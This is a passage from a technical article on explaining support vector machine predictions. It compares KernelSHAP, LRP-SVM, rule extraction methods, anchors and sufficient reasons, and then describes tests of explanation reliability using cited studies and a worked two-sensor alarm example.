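In KernelSHAP's explanations of the RBF and Tanimoto SVMs, both present and absent features supported correct predictions. This is closer to what Siemers and Bajorath found for forests, and it suggests that the contrast they reported between SVMs and forests came partly from the definitions. KernelSHAP's values for the two SVMs also had a correlation of 0.94, which would be hard to explain if the values were mainly sampling noise.

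To test which ranking was better, Lamens and Bajorath removed the least important features first, retrained the models and tested them again. Both kinds of ranking preserved accuracy about equally well, and much better than removing features at random. Accuracy stayed fairly stable until they had removed about 2,000 of the 2,048 features. They concluded that no method is currently preferable and recommended using more than one.

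This test shows that both methods can find features that carry information about activity, but not that their explanations of individual compounds were equally good. The researchers first added up the attributions over all test compounds, so errors in single cases could cancel out. Retraining also produces a new SVM, which can make up for a lost feature by using a related one, but an operator needs to know which features led to a particular decision by the SVM in use.

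Even exact Shapley values depend on the kernel. Roth and Bajorath (2024), in *Machine learning models with distinct Shapley value explanations for chemical compound predictions*, calculated them for SVMs with Tanimoto, RBF, polynomial and sigmoid kernels. All four SVMs had an accuracy of at least 0.95, but the same part of a molecule could count for activity with one kernel and against it with another. These explanations may all be correct, because different SVMs can reach the same decision in different ways. But changing the kernel during an update could change the reasons operators see, even if no decision changes. A chemist also shouldn't take one SVM's attributions as evidence of how the molecule itself works.

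### An RBF SVM as a neural network

Bley and colleagues use the kernel in another way, starting from the decision boundary. They rewrite an RBF SVM as a neural network that assigns each case the same class as the SVM does, then trace the network's output back to the features using layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), which researchers often use on neural networks. LRP works backward from the output, dividing it among the units in each layer until it reaches the inputs.

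In an early success for LRP, researchers applied it to an SVM that recognised horses in photographs and found that the classifier relied partly on a copyright tag. Many of the horse photographs carried the tag, so measuring accuracy on similar photographs could not reveal the problem. Like the newsgroup headers that LIME uncovered, the tag was plainly a bad reason for a classification.

The rewriting for the RBF kernel works by comparing pairs of support vectors, one from each class:

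1. For each pair, a linear unit measures how much closer the case is to the positive support vector than to the negative one. It also takes account of their weights.
2. For each negative support vector, a smooth maximum combines its pairs, so the closest positive support vectors count most.
3. A smooth minimum combines the results, so the closest negative support vectors count most.

If the offset b is zero, the whole network reduces to

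g(x) = (1/γ) · log(P/N)

where P is the weighted sum of similarities to the positive support vectors and N is the same sum for the negative ones. The SVM's decision value is P − N, which is positive exactly when P is greater than N, and so is g. If b isn't zero, it joins the side that it favours.

The logarithm removes the saturation. In the one-sensor example, g(x) = 4x, so the slope at a reading of 2 changes from −0.74 to 4, which has the correct sign. In the two-sensor machine with both readings at 2, each slope changes from −0.46 to about 2.

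The network reproduces the SVM's mistakes, as it should. If b were −0.1 in the one-sensor example, g would also turn negative at readings above about 2.5, and an operator would get a correct explanation of that dangerous decision.

LRP then gives each pair of support vectors a share of the output that depends on how close they are to the case. Within a pair, a feature gets a score only if the two support vectors differ on it. For the alarm at (1, 1), with the recommended setting for sharing the output among pairs, pressure and temperature score 1.93 each. The scores add up to 3.86, but g is 2.65, so an engineer shouldn't present them as percentages of the output.

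The scores can surprise an operator when one reading is much further from usual than the other. For example, the pressure might be 3 standard deviations above usual and the temperature only a third of a standard deviation above. LRP then gives temperature a score of about 1.3 and pressure only 0.04, because the closest no-alarm example also has high pressure and differs only in temperature. These scores are useful to someone who wants to know what would stop the alarm, since a small drop in temperature would be enough. But someone looking for the abnormal reading would check the temperature sensor instead of the pressure sensor.

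### Results on 11 datasets

Bley and colleagues tested the method, which they call LRP-SVM, by removing features in order of their scores and recording whether the SVM's predicted class changed. They filled each gap with values that were plausible given the remaining features. The result for each dataset is an average between −1 and 1, which is lower if the class changes sooner.

| Dataset | SHAP | LRP-SVM | Largest standard deviation |
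|---|---|---|---|
| BreastMNIST (images) | 0.345 | 0.040 | 0.065 |
| Breast Cancer | 0.505 | 0.503 | 0.036 |
| Car Evaluation | 0.023 | 0.058 | 0.021 |
| Catalyst | −0.040 | −0.116 | 0.077 |
| Concrete | 0.678 | 0.655 | 0.031 |
| Diabetes Risk | 0.336 | 0.234 | 0.048 |
| PneumoniaMNIST (images) | 0.587 | 0.354 | 0.039 |
| Raisin | 0.601 | 0.611 | 0.020 |
| Real Estate Valuation | 0.383 | 0.385 | 0.044 |
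| Rice | 0.709 | 0.696 | 0.016 |
| Wine Quality | 0.326 | 0.277 | 0.020 |

LRP-SVM did better than SHAP on eight datasets, and SHAP did better on Car Evaluation, Raisin and Real Estate Valuation. Only five of the 11 differences are larger than the standard deviation in the last column. LRP-SVM did better in four of these and SHAP in one, Car Evaluation. On the catalyst data, another method tested, replacing one feature at a time with its average, scored −0.186, better than both.

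SHAP was also at a disadvantage because it used only ten random orders for removing the features. LRP-SVM had its largest leads on the two image datasets, where every pixel is a feature and ten orders are a very small sample. More orders might have narrowed the gap but would have taken longer, while LRP-SVM needs only about as much computation as two SVM predictions. The test also favors methods that find features that change the class, which suits LRP-SVM because it works from the boundary. SHAP explains the size of the decision value, which an operator may want explained instead.

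Rewriting the SVM as a network is useful even without LRP. Bley and colleagues multiplied each feature by the slope of the output, first for the original SVM and then for the network. The network's explanations scored better on every dataset, and adding LRP improved the results further. Replacing f with g is an easy improvement for engineers who already use slopes.

The method still gives one score per feature, so a single explanation can't show that two readings act together, but a plot of many explanations can. Bley and colleagues explained an SVM's ratings of 4,894 white wines and plotted each wine's sugar score against its sugar content. In wines with little chloride, a moderate amount of sugar was best for the rating, while in wines with a lot of chloride, more sugar always lowered it. An engineer could do the same for a machine by plotting the pressure scores separately for high and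 low temperatures before deciding what to tell the operator about pressure.

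## Extracting rules from a trained SVM

An attribution gives pressure and temperature one number each, so it can't express that the alarm depends on the two together. An if-then rule can. Four rules describe the two-sensor machine completely:

- If pressure and temperature are both above usual, sound the alarm.
- If both are below usual, sound the alarm.
- If pressure is above usual and temperature below, don't sound it.
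- If pressure is below usual and temperature above, don't sound it.

The rules give the same class as both the quadratic SVM and the RBF version for every input. In this example, anyone can read the rules off the formula x₁ · x₂, but when an SVM has hundreds of support vectors, software has to find them. Some extraction methods need only the classes that the SVM predicts, while others also use its support vectors or its decision function.

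### Training a tree on the SVM's answers

The simplest method uses the SVM only as a source of labels:

1. Train the SVM.
2. Replace the label of each training example with the class the SVM predicts for it.
3. If there are few examples, generate artificial ones and let the SVM label them too.
4. Train a decision tree or a rule learner on the relabelled data.
5. Measure how often the rules and the SVM agree on new cases.

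Relabelling the data with the SVM's predictions and training a rule learner on the result works with any kernel. Martens, Huysmans and colleagues (2008), in *Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, add that relabelling cleans the data. Where two classes overlap, the original labels contradict one another, but the SVM's labels change only at its boundary, so the rule learner has an easier task.

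A decision tree asks one question at a time, and each path from the first question to an answer is a rule. Tree learners such as C4.5 choose questions by entropy, a measure of how mixed a group is. If p is the share of alarms in the group, its entropy is

−p log₂ p − (1 − p) log₂(1 − p)

Entropy is 1 when half the cases are alarms and 0 when all cases have the same class. The learner searches for the question that lowers the average entropy most.

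On the four training examples of the two-sensor machine, no first question helps. Asking whether the pressure is above usual leaves one alarm and one non-alarm on each side, so the entropy stays at 1, and the same is true of temperature. A learner that stops when no question helps would produce no rules. More data hardly helps. If the readings are spread evenly over a square centred on zero, about half the readings on each side of any threshold are alarms, whichever sensor is used, so chance decides the first question. If that question is whether the pressure is above 0.5, the finished tree needs six rules instead of four.

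Trepan, a 1996 method for neural networks that also works for SVMs, lets one question combine several conditions, in the form "do at least M of these N conditions hold?" Asking whether both readings are higher than usual lowers the average entropy from 1 to 0.69, and a second question of the same kind completes the tree.

Trepan also generates extra cases when too few training examples reach a question. With 200 examples and even splits, only about six would be left after five questions. Trepan draws each feature's value separately, so, like LIME, it can produce unrealistic combinations. To reduce this, it re-estimates the feature distributions from the examples that reach each question, if the new distributions differ significantly from those one level up.

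Martens, Baesens and Van Gestel (2009) place the extra cases near the support vectors instead, because these usually lie close to the boundary. They report that their method, ALBA, made the rules more accurate and easier to understand on several public datasets. ALBA needs access to the support vectors, and if a large γ turns most of the training set into support vectors, the extra cases are no longer concentrated near the boundary. It also wouldn't help with the two-sensor machine, because adding cases around the four corners doesn't make the first question any more informative.

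### Using only the support vectors

Barakat and Diederich (2005), in *Eclectic Rule-Extraction from Support Vector Machines*, train the tree only on the support vectors, relabelled with the SVM's predictions. This can work very well. In the earlier example of a linear SVM with support vectors at readings of 1 and 2, a tree that splits halfway between them finds the SVM's exact boundary of 1.5. But the tree may have very little data to learn from. In one of their experiments, on hepatitis patients, the SVM had 15 support vectors, fewer than the 18 risk factors in the data.

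Another method, SQRex-SVM, searches for a rule that fits correctly classified support vectors of one class, sets aside those the rule covers, and repeats the search on the rest. Burkart and Huber note that it handles only two classes and produces rules for only one of them. If that class is "alarm", the only explanation the operator gets when the alarm does not sound is that no rule applied.

### Building boxes around examples

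A rule such as "pressure between 0 and 2 and temperature between 0 and 3" describes a box. Núñez, Angulo and Català (2002), in *Rule extraction from support vector machines*, build such boxes from support vectors and prototypes, which are the centres of clusters of examples:

1. Find one prototype for each class.
2. Draw a box centred on the prototype that reaches to the farthest support vector in the same group.
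3. Check whether the box extends into the other class, for example by asking the SVM to classify its corners.
4. If it doesn't, turn the box into a rule. If it does, divide the examples into more clusters and try again, up to a set number of rounds.

For the two-sensor machine, the prototype of the two alarms is (0, 0), which isn't an alarm, and the box around it covers all four corners. Dividing the alarms into two clusters makes each prototype coincide with a support vector, so each box shrinks to a single point. With more data the boxes would have a useful size, but they could still overlap or leave gaps, so a case may match two conflicting rules or none. Martens and colleagues also point out in their overview that every rule includes every measurement, so a machine with 30 sensors would get rules with 30 conditions.

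On 12 artificial datasets, the boxes' error rate was at most three percentage points higher than the SVM's. On the iris data, which describe three species of flower by four measurements, the average error was 3% for the SVM and 4.7% for the boxes. One printed rule requires *Iris setosa* to have petals between 1.90 and 2.03 cm long, although nearly all setosa petals in these data are shorter. This is probably a misprint, and a botanist would notice it at once, which is an advantage of rules over a list of support vectors. Núñez and colleagues also offer ellipsoids, which follow curved boundaries more naturally, but each ellipsoid is a quadratic formula in all the measurements, which an operator can't read.

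Fu, Wang and colleagues also use the decision function in *Linguistic Rule Extraction from Support Vector Machine Classifiers*. Their method starts at each support vector and moves along one measurement at a time until the decision value reaches zero. The crossing points become the sides of a box. Starting from the alarm at (1, 1), f falls to zero when either the pressure or the temperature drops to 0. It never reaches zero when either one rises, so the rule is "pressure above 0 and temperature above 0". The four support vectors give exactly the four quadrant rules.

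Box-shaped rules can misclassify points near a slanted boundary. Suppose a linear SVM trained on an alarm at (1, 1) and a non-alarm at (0, 0) has the decision function f = x₁ + x₂ − 1. The crossing points again give a box with its corner at (0, 0), which includes the non-alarm. A tuning step then moves one side just far enough to exclude that example. The rule would still classify (0.1, 0.1) as an alarm, although the SVM's decision value there is −0.8.

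A method by Fung and others avoids this error for linear SVMs by keeping each box entirely on one side of the boundary and filling the remaining space with smaller and smaller boxes. If both measurements run from 0 to 1, the largest box below the line x₁ + x₂ = 1 covers half the area under it, three boxes cover three quarters, and covering 99% takes 127. So even a linear SVM with two weights can need a long list of rules.

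### Learning logic programs

*White-box Induction From SVM Models* (Shakerin and Gupta, 2020) presents SHAP-FOIL, which uses support vectors and SHAP values to build rules. SHAP-FOIL assigns each example to the support vector that contributes most to its classification, measured by αᵢyᵢK(xᵢ, x). It starts with the support vector that has the most examples and builds a rule by adding conditions in the order of that support vector's SHAP values. For a numerical feature, the condition is the range found among the assigned examples. SHAP-FOIL keeps the rule if it is accurate enough, removes the examples the rule covers, and moves on to the next support vector.

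The result is a logic program, a list of rules that a computer can also run. One of its six rules for heart disease requires a certain thallium test result, a certain type of chest pain and angina during exercise. Another requires a maximum heart rate between 106 and 154. Such ranges run from the lowest to the highest value among the assigned examples, so a patient with an extreme reading may match no rule even if the SVM would predict heart disease. The conditions also depend on SHAP's background data.

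Rule-extraction research from 2025 and 2026 concentrates on models made of many decision trees, and little of it is specific to SVMs. *Interpreting Random Forests* (2026) explains this focus by noting that every path through such a tree is already a rule. An SVM contains no ready-made rules. The method in *Extracting Interpretable Models from Tree Ensembles* (Liu, Mazumder and Radchenko, 2025) lets the user limit both the number of rules and the number of features that interact in each. An engineer could train a set of trees on the SVM's labels and then apply this method, but the rules would approximate the trees, which themselves only approximate the SVM.

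### How well the rules match

The first rows of the table come from Barakat and Diederich's *Learning-based rule-extraction from support vector machines*, which trained trees on relabelled data. The next rows come from their 2005 study of support vectors. The rows on boxes come from Fu and colleagues, and the last four rows come from Shakerin and Gupta.

| Method | Dataset | SVM accuracy | Rule accuracy | Fidelity | Rules |
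|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Tree on relabelled data | Diabetes | 92% | 93% | 93% | 2 |
| | Heart disease | 72% | 74% | 79% | 3 |
| | Breast cancer | 87% | 85% | 88% | 2 |
| | Hepatitis | 83% | 83% | 100% | 2 |
| Tree on support vectors (linear SVM) | Diabetes | 95% | 93% | 92% | 3 |
| | Heart disease | 74% | 82.5% | 88% | 2 |
| | Breast cancer | 83% | 82% | 91% | 3 |
| | Hepatitis | 83% | 85% | 96% | 1 |
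| Boxes (RBF SVM) | Mushroom | 100% | 100% | 100% | 7 |
| | Wine | 99.3% | 99.3% | 99.3% | 6 |
| | Breast cancer | 97.8% | 97.5% | 99.3% | 7 |
| Boxes (linear SVM) | Mushroom | 98.7% | 99.1% | 97.8% | 6 |
| | Wine | 97.2% | 100% | 97.2% | 4 |
| | Breast cancer | 97.3% | 94.2% | 95.6% | 4 |
| SHAP-FOIL | Credit | 84% | 83% | not reported | 22 |
| | Heart disease | 80% | 90% | not reported | 6 |
| | Breast cancer | 96% | 95% | not reported | 5 |
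| | Autism | 100% | 94% | 94% | 6 |

These rule sets are short and have high fidelity, but the datasets are small and old. In the 2005 study, the rules for heart disease were 8.5 percentage points more accurate than the SVM, a difference of only six or seven of the 77 test patients. The SVM accuracies also vary oddly between studies. Barakat and Diederich's linear SVM classified 95% of diabetes cases correctly, while one trained by Rocha Filho and colleagues on data from the same source classified 77% correctly. On breast cancer, Barakat and Diederich's SVM reached 83% and Fu and colleagues' reached 97%. Barakat and Diederich had removed incomplete and repeated records, which may explain part of these differences, but the numbers are a weak basis for ranking the methods.

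Fu and colleagues' box-shaped rules matched the RBF SVMs better than the linear ones on all three datasets. The rules for the RBF SVMs also had fewer conditions, averaging 3.3 to 5.3 per rule compared with 7 to 8 for the linear ones. This fits the difficulty boxes have with slanted boundaries. For breast cancer, three of the nine features appeared in none of the rules, and an SVM trained without those three gave the same classification results.

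Shakerin and Gupta describe their rules as having high fidelity, but they appear to measure this against the true classes, not the SVM's predictions. With two classes, the accuracies of the SVM and the rules only limit how often the two can agree. For the credit data, agreement could be between 67% and 99%. For heart disease it can't exceed 90%, because the rules are 10 percentage points more accurate than the SVM and so must disagree with it in at least 10% of cases. The rules may well be better at classifying, but they are then a worse explanation of the SVM. The SVM made no errors on the autism data, so the rules' accuracy and fidelity must be equal there, and the table gives 94% for both.

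### Fidelity for each class

Suppose an engineer gives the machine operator only one rule: sound the alarm if both readings are above zero. Over a square centred on zero, this rule agrees with the SVM on 75% of cases. It agrees whenever the SVM raises no alarm, but it misses the half of the SVM's alarms in which both readings are below zero. Its fidelity is therefore 100% for non-alarms and 50% for alarms, and an operator who has to explain an alarm needs the figure for alarms.

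Overall fidelity also depends on the test cases. If pressure and temperature had a correlation of 0.9, both would be below their usual levels in about 43% of cases, and the same rule's fidelity would drop to 57%. In a factory where the SVM sounds the alarm in 2% of cases, a rule that never sounds it has a fidelity of 98%.

None of the studies in the table reports fidelity for each class, which could matter a great deal for the hepatitis data. In the 2005 study, 48 of the 59 training patients were in one class. If the test patients were similar, always predicting that class would be right about 81% of the time, just below the reported 83% to 85%. An SVM and a rule set that both put nearly everyone in the larger class would agree on almost every patient, but the rules would explain little about the SVM's decisions.

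### Rules for credit decisions

A loan officer has to give reasons for refusals, so the rules for refusing applicants matter most. In an example from their overview, Martens and colleagues relabelled the applicants in the German credit data with an SVM's predictions, then trained RIPPER, a rule learner, on the result. RIPPER produced five rules for bad applicants and classed everyone else as good. One rule covers people whose checking account is overdrawn and whose loan runs for at least 30 months.

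The fourth rule classes applicants as bad if they have never taken credit or have duly repaid all their credit. Martens and colleagues call this unintuitive and warn that such rules can keep a bank from using a model. A loan officer would object to the rule immediately but could miss the same fault in a table of support vectors. But the rule alone isn't enough to tell whether the SVM learned this pattern or RIPPER introduced it by simplifying. To find out, the engineer can change only the credit history of the affected applicants and check whether the SVM's decision changes.

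The list also has to be read in order. The fourth rule applies only to people the first three don't cover, so quoting it alone would misstate the reason for a refusal. Martens and colleagues therefore converted the list into a decision table, in which order no longer matters. They don't report the accuracy or fidelity of these rules. The abstract of *Comprehensible credit scoring models using rule extraction from support vector machines* (2007) reports that extracted rules lose only a small percentage in performance compared with SVMs.

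Rules that combine measurements can follow a slanted boundary more closely, but they are harder to use. Re-RX, a method for neural networks that also suits SVMs, divides applicants by yes-or-no questions first and then applies a formula. In an example from the overview, an applicant is good if

savings + 1.11 × income − 38,249.74 × insurance − 0.46 × debt > −1,939,300

Few loan officers could explain that to a customer.

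### Rules for one decision

An operator with a single alarm to deal with doesn't need rules for every possible case. An anchor is a rule that covers the case in question and keeps the same class with high probability:

P(same class | the rule holds) ≥ τ

where τ is a threshold such as 0.95. The software changes the features that the rule doesn't mention, asks the SVM for the new classes, and adds conditions until the estimated probability is high enough. Like LIME, this works with any model.

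For the alarm at (1, 1), the rule "both readings are above usual" always holds. Whether a shorter rule passes as an anchor depends on how the software fills in the reading that the rule leaves out. If the software draws the temperature independently of the pressure, "pressure is at least 1" holds in only half of all cases. But if the readings have a correlation of 0.9 and the software preserves this correlation, the rule holds in more than 98% of cases and passes without mentioning the temperature. The operator could then predict the alarm reliably without knowing that a low temperature would silence it.

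A sufficient reason, unlike an anchor, allows no exceptions. *Abduction-Based Explanations for Machine Learning Models* (2018) developed this approach under the name abductive explanation, with neural networks as its main example. *Beyond Explaining Predictions* (2026) points out that a sufficient reason guarantees only the class. In the two-feature example from Rocha Filho and colleagues, the value of x₁ guarantees the positive class, but the decision value can still fall almost to zero.

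For a linear SVM, software can find a sufficient reason quickly. It starts with all the features and tries dropping them one at a time. At each step, it sets every dropped feature to the permitted value that is worst for the current class. If the predicted class does not change, the feature stays out; otherwise it goes back in. Rocha Filho and colleagues do this check with linear programming, a standard optimisation method, in time that grows only polynomially with the number of features.

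The reason the software gives can depend on the order in which it tries to drop features. Suppose f = 2x₁ + x₂ + x₃ − 1.5, where each feature ranges from 0 to 1, and all three equal 1 in the case being explained. If the software drops x₁ first, it must keep x₂ and x₃ as the reason. If it starts with x₂ and x₃, it can drop both and keep only x₁. Neither reason would still guarantee the decision if a feature were removed, but the second is shorter. An operator who saw both might think one was wrong.

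Rocha Filho and colleagues compared their method with anchors on six datasets. Their SVMs could decline to classify borderline cases and refer them to a specialist, and the method explains these referrals too. On sonar data with 60 features, the method took about 0.9 seconds per explanation for the positive class, 286 times faster than the anchor software. However, its guaranteed reasons included between 50 and 56 of the 60 features on average, depending on the class, which is too many for an operator to use. Anchors were no shorter on those data.

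*Probabilistic Explanations for Linear Models* (2025) notes that explanations that hold only with high probability can be far shorter than guaranteed ones. Suppose an SVM adds up 60 features, each between 0 and 1, and raises an alarm if the total exceeds 30. If every feature is at 0.8, an explanation must fix 38 of them at that value to guarantee the alarm. For 95% certainty, fixing about 12 is enough if the others vary independently and uniformly between 0 and 1. A machine operator will usually be better off with the shorter explanation, as long as the engineer states the exceptions and has checked them on real cases.

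### What a kernel SVM allows

With a kernel, the worst value of a dropped feature may lie inside its range instead of at an end, so the software has to search a curved function. *ReasonX* (2026) describes finding sufficient reasons as intractable in general, and Rocha Filho and colleagues leave nonlinear SVMs to future work. Sufficient reasons are easy to find for the two-sensor machine. Neither reading alone guarantees the alarm, so the only sufficient reason at (1, 1) is both readings together.

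Engineers can sometimes prove a guarantee for a kernel SVM without an exact search, by calculating a lower limit for the decision value over a whole box. Take the RBF version (γ = 0.5) and let both readings vary between 0.5 and 1.5. Assume the lowest possible similarity to each alarm example and the highest possible similarity to each non-alarm example. The decision value is then at least

1.34 × (0.779 + 0.002 − 0.325 − 0.325) = 0.18

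so the alarm sounds everywhere in the box. For readings between 0.1 and 1.9, the same calculation gives −0.87. The alarm sounds everywhere in that box too, but the calculation can't prove it because it combines worst cases that can't occur together. A negative limit therefore means "unknown", and an engineer shouldn't report it as "no guarantee exists".

*A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning* (2021) found only one verification method for SVMs, by Ranzato and Zanella. It handles linear, polynomial and RBF kernels, and it computes tighter bounds than simple intervals give because it tracks how quantities depend on the same inputs. They designed it to prove that small changes to a case leave the class unchanged. Such a proof could let an operator know, for example, that "the alarm would still sound if both readings were off by half a standard deviation". It is much harder to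 prove that the class stays the same when a feature can take any value in its range.

### Replacing the SVM with its rules

If a short list of rules is nearly as accurate as the SVM, the engineer could replace the SVM with the rules. The rules would then be the actual reason for each decision, and their fidelity to the SVM would no longer matter. Martens and colleagues make this case for banks in their overview. Under the Basel II capital requirements, supervisors review credit risk models, which must be transparent and easy to understand, so Martens and colleagues consider SVMs less suitable than the rules extracted from them.

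The SVM may still be worth training, because rules learned from it can be more accurate than rules learned directly from the data. SHAP-FOIL was more accurate than ALEPH, an established program for learning logic rules, on seven of eight datasets. The two programs also search for rules in different ways, so the SVM may not account for all of the improvement. An engineer can test this for a particular application by training the same rule learner twice, once on the original labels and once on the SVM's predictions.

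One argument for keeping the SVM is that extracted rules are sometimes less accurate. On the autism data, the rules were wrong in 6% of cases, while the SVM made no errors. Rules also give only a class, whereas a fraud analyst can use an SVM's decision values to check the most suspicious payments first. Finally, SVMs are often chosen for data with thousands of features, such as text, and Martens and colleagues knew of no extraction method that worked well on such data.

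Whether to replace the SVM with the extracted rules should depend on errors in each class, measured on held-out cases. A rule set that is as accurate as the SVM overall but misses more fraud isn't an adequate replacement. If the rules match the SVM on both kinds of error, and nobody needs the decision value, keeping the SVM only adds the risk that its decision and the explanation disagree. If the rules don't match it, the software can compare the two for every case and show a rule only when it gives the SVM's class. With a fidelity of 92%, the other 8% of decisions would need another kind of explanation or human review.

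## Testing explanations for reliability and choosing among the methods

LIME and SHAP return a ranked list of features for any SVM and any case, and the list gives no hint of whether a second run would produce the same one. An engineer should therefore test the explanations before an operator sees them, on perhaps 50 held-out cases that include both classes and some borderline decisions. Seven tests, in this order, need no operators:

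1. Explain each case at least ten times with different random seeds. A bad result is a top feature that drops out or changes places from run to run.
2. Halve and double LIME's kernel width, and redraw SHAP's background data from the same kind of case. A bad result is a top feature that disappears or changes sign.
3. Check the R² of LIME's formula, or the fidelity of extracted rules for each class. An R² of 0.5 means that the formula misses half of the variation in the SVM's output around the case.
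4. Change each measurement by about as much as its sensor's error and explain the case again. A bad result is a new ranking when the decision value has hardly moved.
5. Replace the top-ranked features and watch the decision value. A bad result is that it moves towards the boundary no faster than when the engineer replaces randomly chosen features.
6. Explain a model whose true reasons the engineer knows. A bad result is that those reasons are missing from the top of the list.
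7. If the SVM has an RBF kernel, compute how similar the altered cases are to their nearest support vector. A bad result is that most of these similarities are close to zero.

The tests catch only accidental faults, because a model's owner can also make such explanations misleading on purpose.

### How far apart two features must be

Conti, Parafita and Brando (2026) quantify the first test in *Measuring Explainer Stability via Attribution Separability*. They treat a feature's attribution as a spread of values over many runs and score how little the spreads of two features overlap, from 0 for identical spreads to 1 for spreads that do not overlap. They trust the order of two features only if the score is at least 0.9. For bell-shaped spreads of equal width, the two averages must then be at least about 2.7 standard deviations apart.

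For the two-sensor machine with 28 unused sensors, 1,000 samples are too few for LIME to rank the sensors reliably, because the coefficients of a real sensor and an unused one differ by less than two standard deviations. With 5,000 samples, the gap exceeds four standard deviations, which is enough for a reliable ranking.

The engineer can report tied features, such as pressure and temperature, as an unordered group. Conti and colleagues tested this with LIME explanations of a random forest that predicts which customers will leave. The top six features ranked clearly above the rest in about 60% of explanations, but the top four did so in only about 30%. A list cut at a round number can therefore be less reliable than one with a few more features.

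A method can also pass this stability test and be completely wrong. For example, a program that always listed the sensors in alphabetical order would be perfectly stable, but the order would be unrelated to how the model made its decision.

Repeated LIME runs are useful even if their explanations differ. In *Evaluating Explainable Methods for Predictive Process Analytics*, Velmurugan, Ouyang and colleagues (2020) explained each prediction ten times and kept the features that appeared most often. LIME's feature lists were least stable on hospital records, with stability scores as low as 0.20, where 1 means identical lists. Yet the features kept for these records did about as well in a fidelity test as those kept for datasets with more stable lists.

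### Settings and local fit

A change of settings has a real effect only if it changes the explanation more than a rerun does. Patel (2026), in *When Feature Representation Changes Local Explanations*, measured both kinds of change for a random forest that predicts income from census data. Patel replaced each person's age with the midpoint of an age group, using six different groupings. In four of them, LIME's coefficient for age changed no more than it did between two runs on the original data. Without the reruns, those changes would have looked like effects of the grouping. KernelSHAP's attribution changed by 2.4 to 59 times its rerun noise, so the grouping did affect it.

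When SHAP attributions change with the background data, the engineer should check whether the cause is the sample size or the type of case used. If two random samples of 100 normal cases give different attributions, the samples are too small. Attributions based on normal cases may also differ from those based on faulty cases, but neither set is wrong, because each compares the prediction with a different baseline.

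LIME's local fit is often poor. In Patel's study, the median R² of its formulas was 0.545, and a fifth of them scored below 0.5. R² also stayed almost constant when the attributions changed, so it is useful only for rejecting explanations with low values. KernelSHAP has no comparable figure, since its attributions add up to the right total by construction.

If R² is low, adding a feature can show what the explanation is missing. For the alarm at (1, 1), adding the product of pressure and temperature as a third feature raises R² from 46% to 100%, so the engineer can see that the two readings act together. With 30 sensors there are 435 such products, so it makes sense to try only those of the top few features.

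### Small changes to the case

*Measuring the Fragility of Trust* scores the fourth test by adding 3% random noise to each measurement 20 times. The score is 1 minus the ratio of the average change in the attributions to their original size. Each feature's weight is inversely proportional to its rank, so a change in the top feature counts most. Suppose two features have attributions of 0.50 and 0.25, and noise changes each by 0.05. Their weights are 2/3 and 1/3, the weighted size is 0.417, and the score is 1 − 0.05/0.417 = 0.88.

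Noise of 3% doesn't suit standardised readings, because a reading of 0.1 would move by only 0.003 and a reading of 3 by 0.09, although the sensor is equally accurate at both. An engineer should instead set the noise to the sensor's specified accuracy, such as half a degree. The original and altered cases should also use the same random seed, or the test will count sampling noise a second time.

Average scores can hide bad cases. For one model that predicted which employees would leave, scores for individual explanations ranged from 0 to 0.89, although 87% of the model's predictions were correct. Stable predictions don't guarantee stable explanations either. The correlation between prediction stability and explanation stability was 0.72 for random forests but only 0.33 for LightGBM.

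An explanation that never changes is suspect too. With its default bins, LIME gives identical explanations for mild and severe alarms. The same bins can also make an explanation change abruptly when the decision value hardly moves, as when a drop in pressure from 0.68 to 0.66 puts the reading in another bin.

### Why removal tests can mislead

The fifth test is less decisive than it sounds because the engineer can't remove a reading from an SVM, only replace it with another value, and the result depends on that value. For the alarm at (1, 1), replacing the pressure with its average of 0 lowers the decision value from 1 to 0, and replacing the temperature as well changes nothing more, so whichever reading is replaced second seems irrelevant. If the engineer fills in −1 instead, the decision value drops to −1 after the first replacement and returns to 1 after the second.

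An RBF kernel adds another problem, because a change in the decision value can reflect how unusual the altered case is rather than how important the sensor is. Suppose a third sensor read almost exactly 0 in every training example, faulty or normal, so it doesn't help detect faults. Setting it to 3 when γ = 0.5 multiplies every similarity by exp(−4.5), or about 0.011. If b is 0, a decision value of 1 falls to about 0.01, which makes the sensor look like the most important one. The class stays the same because the similarities to both classes shrink equally.

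Removal tests also favour explanation methods that work the same way. Pereira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Local Explainability Metrics for Machine Learning Models on Tabular Data*, compared LIME, KernelSHAP and feature ablation, which replaces one feature at a time with its average and records the change in output. They scored faithfulness from −1 to 1 by altering features and checking whether the output changed as the attributions implied. On cases that all the models classified correctly, ablation averaged between 0.81 and 0.94, far higher than LIME or KernelSHAP. Pereira and colleagues attribute this to the similarity between how ablation and the test work. On a second test, which removed features cumulatively, the three methods scored almost the same.

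Sarpong and Commey describe retraining the model after each removal as the standard remedy, so that the altered cases are no longer unlike its training data. But the results then apply to new SVMs instead of the original, as in the test by Lamens and Bajorath. It is better to keep the original SVM and replace the removed values with values from real cases that have similar remaining features. For comparison, the engineer should also replace the same number of randomly chosen features, since any large change to a case may weaken an RBF SVM's decision.

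### Models with known reasons

The easiest model for the sixth test is a linear SVM trained on the same data. Each feature's interventional SHAP value should equal its weight times the feature's difference from its average, and LIME coefficients computed without binning should be proportional to the weights. Any other result means the settings are wrong.

Comparing an explanation with a model's true reasons is a fair test only if those reasons are identified correctly. Psychoula and colleagues took the ten features with the largest weights in a logistic regression as the true reasons for its fraud decisions. For one payment, LIME's explanation included seven of them and SHAP's included eight, while ten features picked at random from the 24 in the data would include about four. But the features with the largest weights may not be the ones that decided this payment, so some of the features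 counted as wrong may be correct.

An explanation method that works on a linear model may fail on a curved one. For a harder test, the engineer can keep the real measurements, invent labels from a rule such as "alarm if pressure and temperature deviate in the same direction", and train an RBF SVM on them. The SVM must classify new cases well before the engineer checks whether the explanation reflects the rule, because an accurate explanation of an SVM that hasn't learned the rule would leave the rule out.

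The opposite check is to shuffle the labels and retrain. Shuffling removes any real relationship between the inputs and the labels, so the new SVM's explanations should differ from the original's. If the same sensors still rank highest, the ranking probably reflects the data's scale or the sampling. Sarpong and Commey list published results of such randomisation checks for many gradient methods but none for LIME or KernelSHAP.

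*Metamorphic Testing with the Rashomon Set* (2026) compared equally accurate models and found that LIME and SHAP identify the top features correctly in most cases, but that neither always gets the direction of their effect right. On wine data, LIME ranked the same feature first for all 27 models and every test case, even though the models came from two different families. SHAP preserved more of the differences between models. So when LIME ranks the same feature first for several models, that is weak evidence that they all rely on it most.

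### Altered cases far from every support vector

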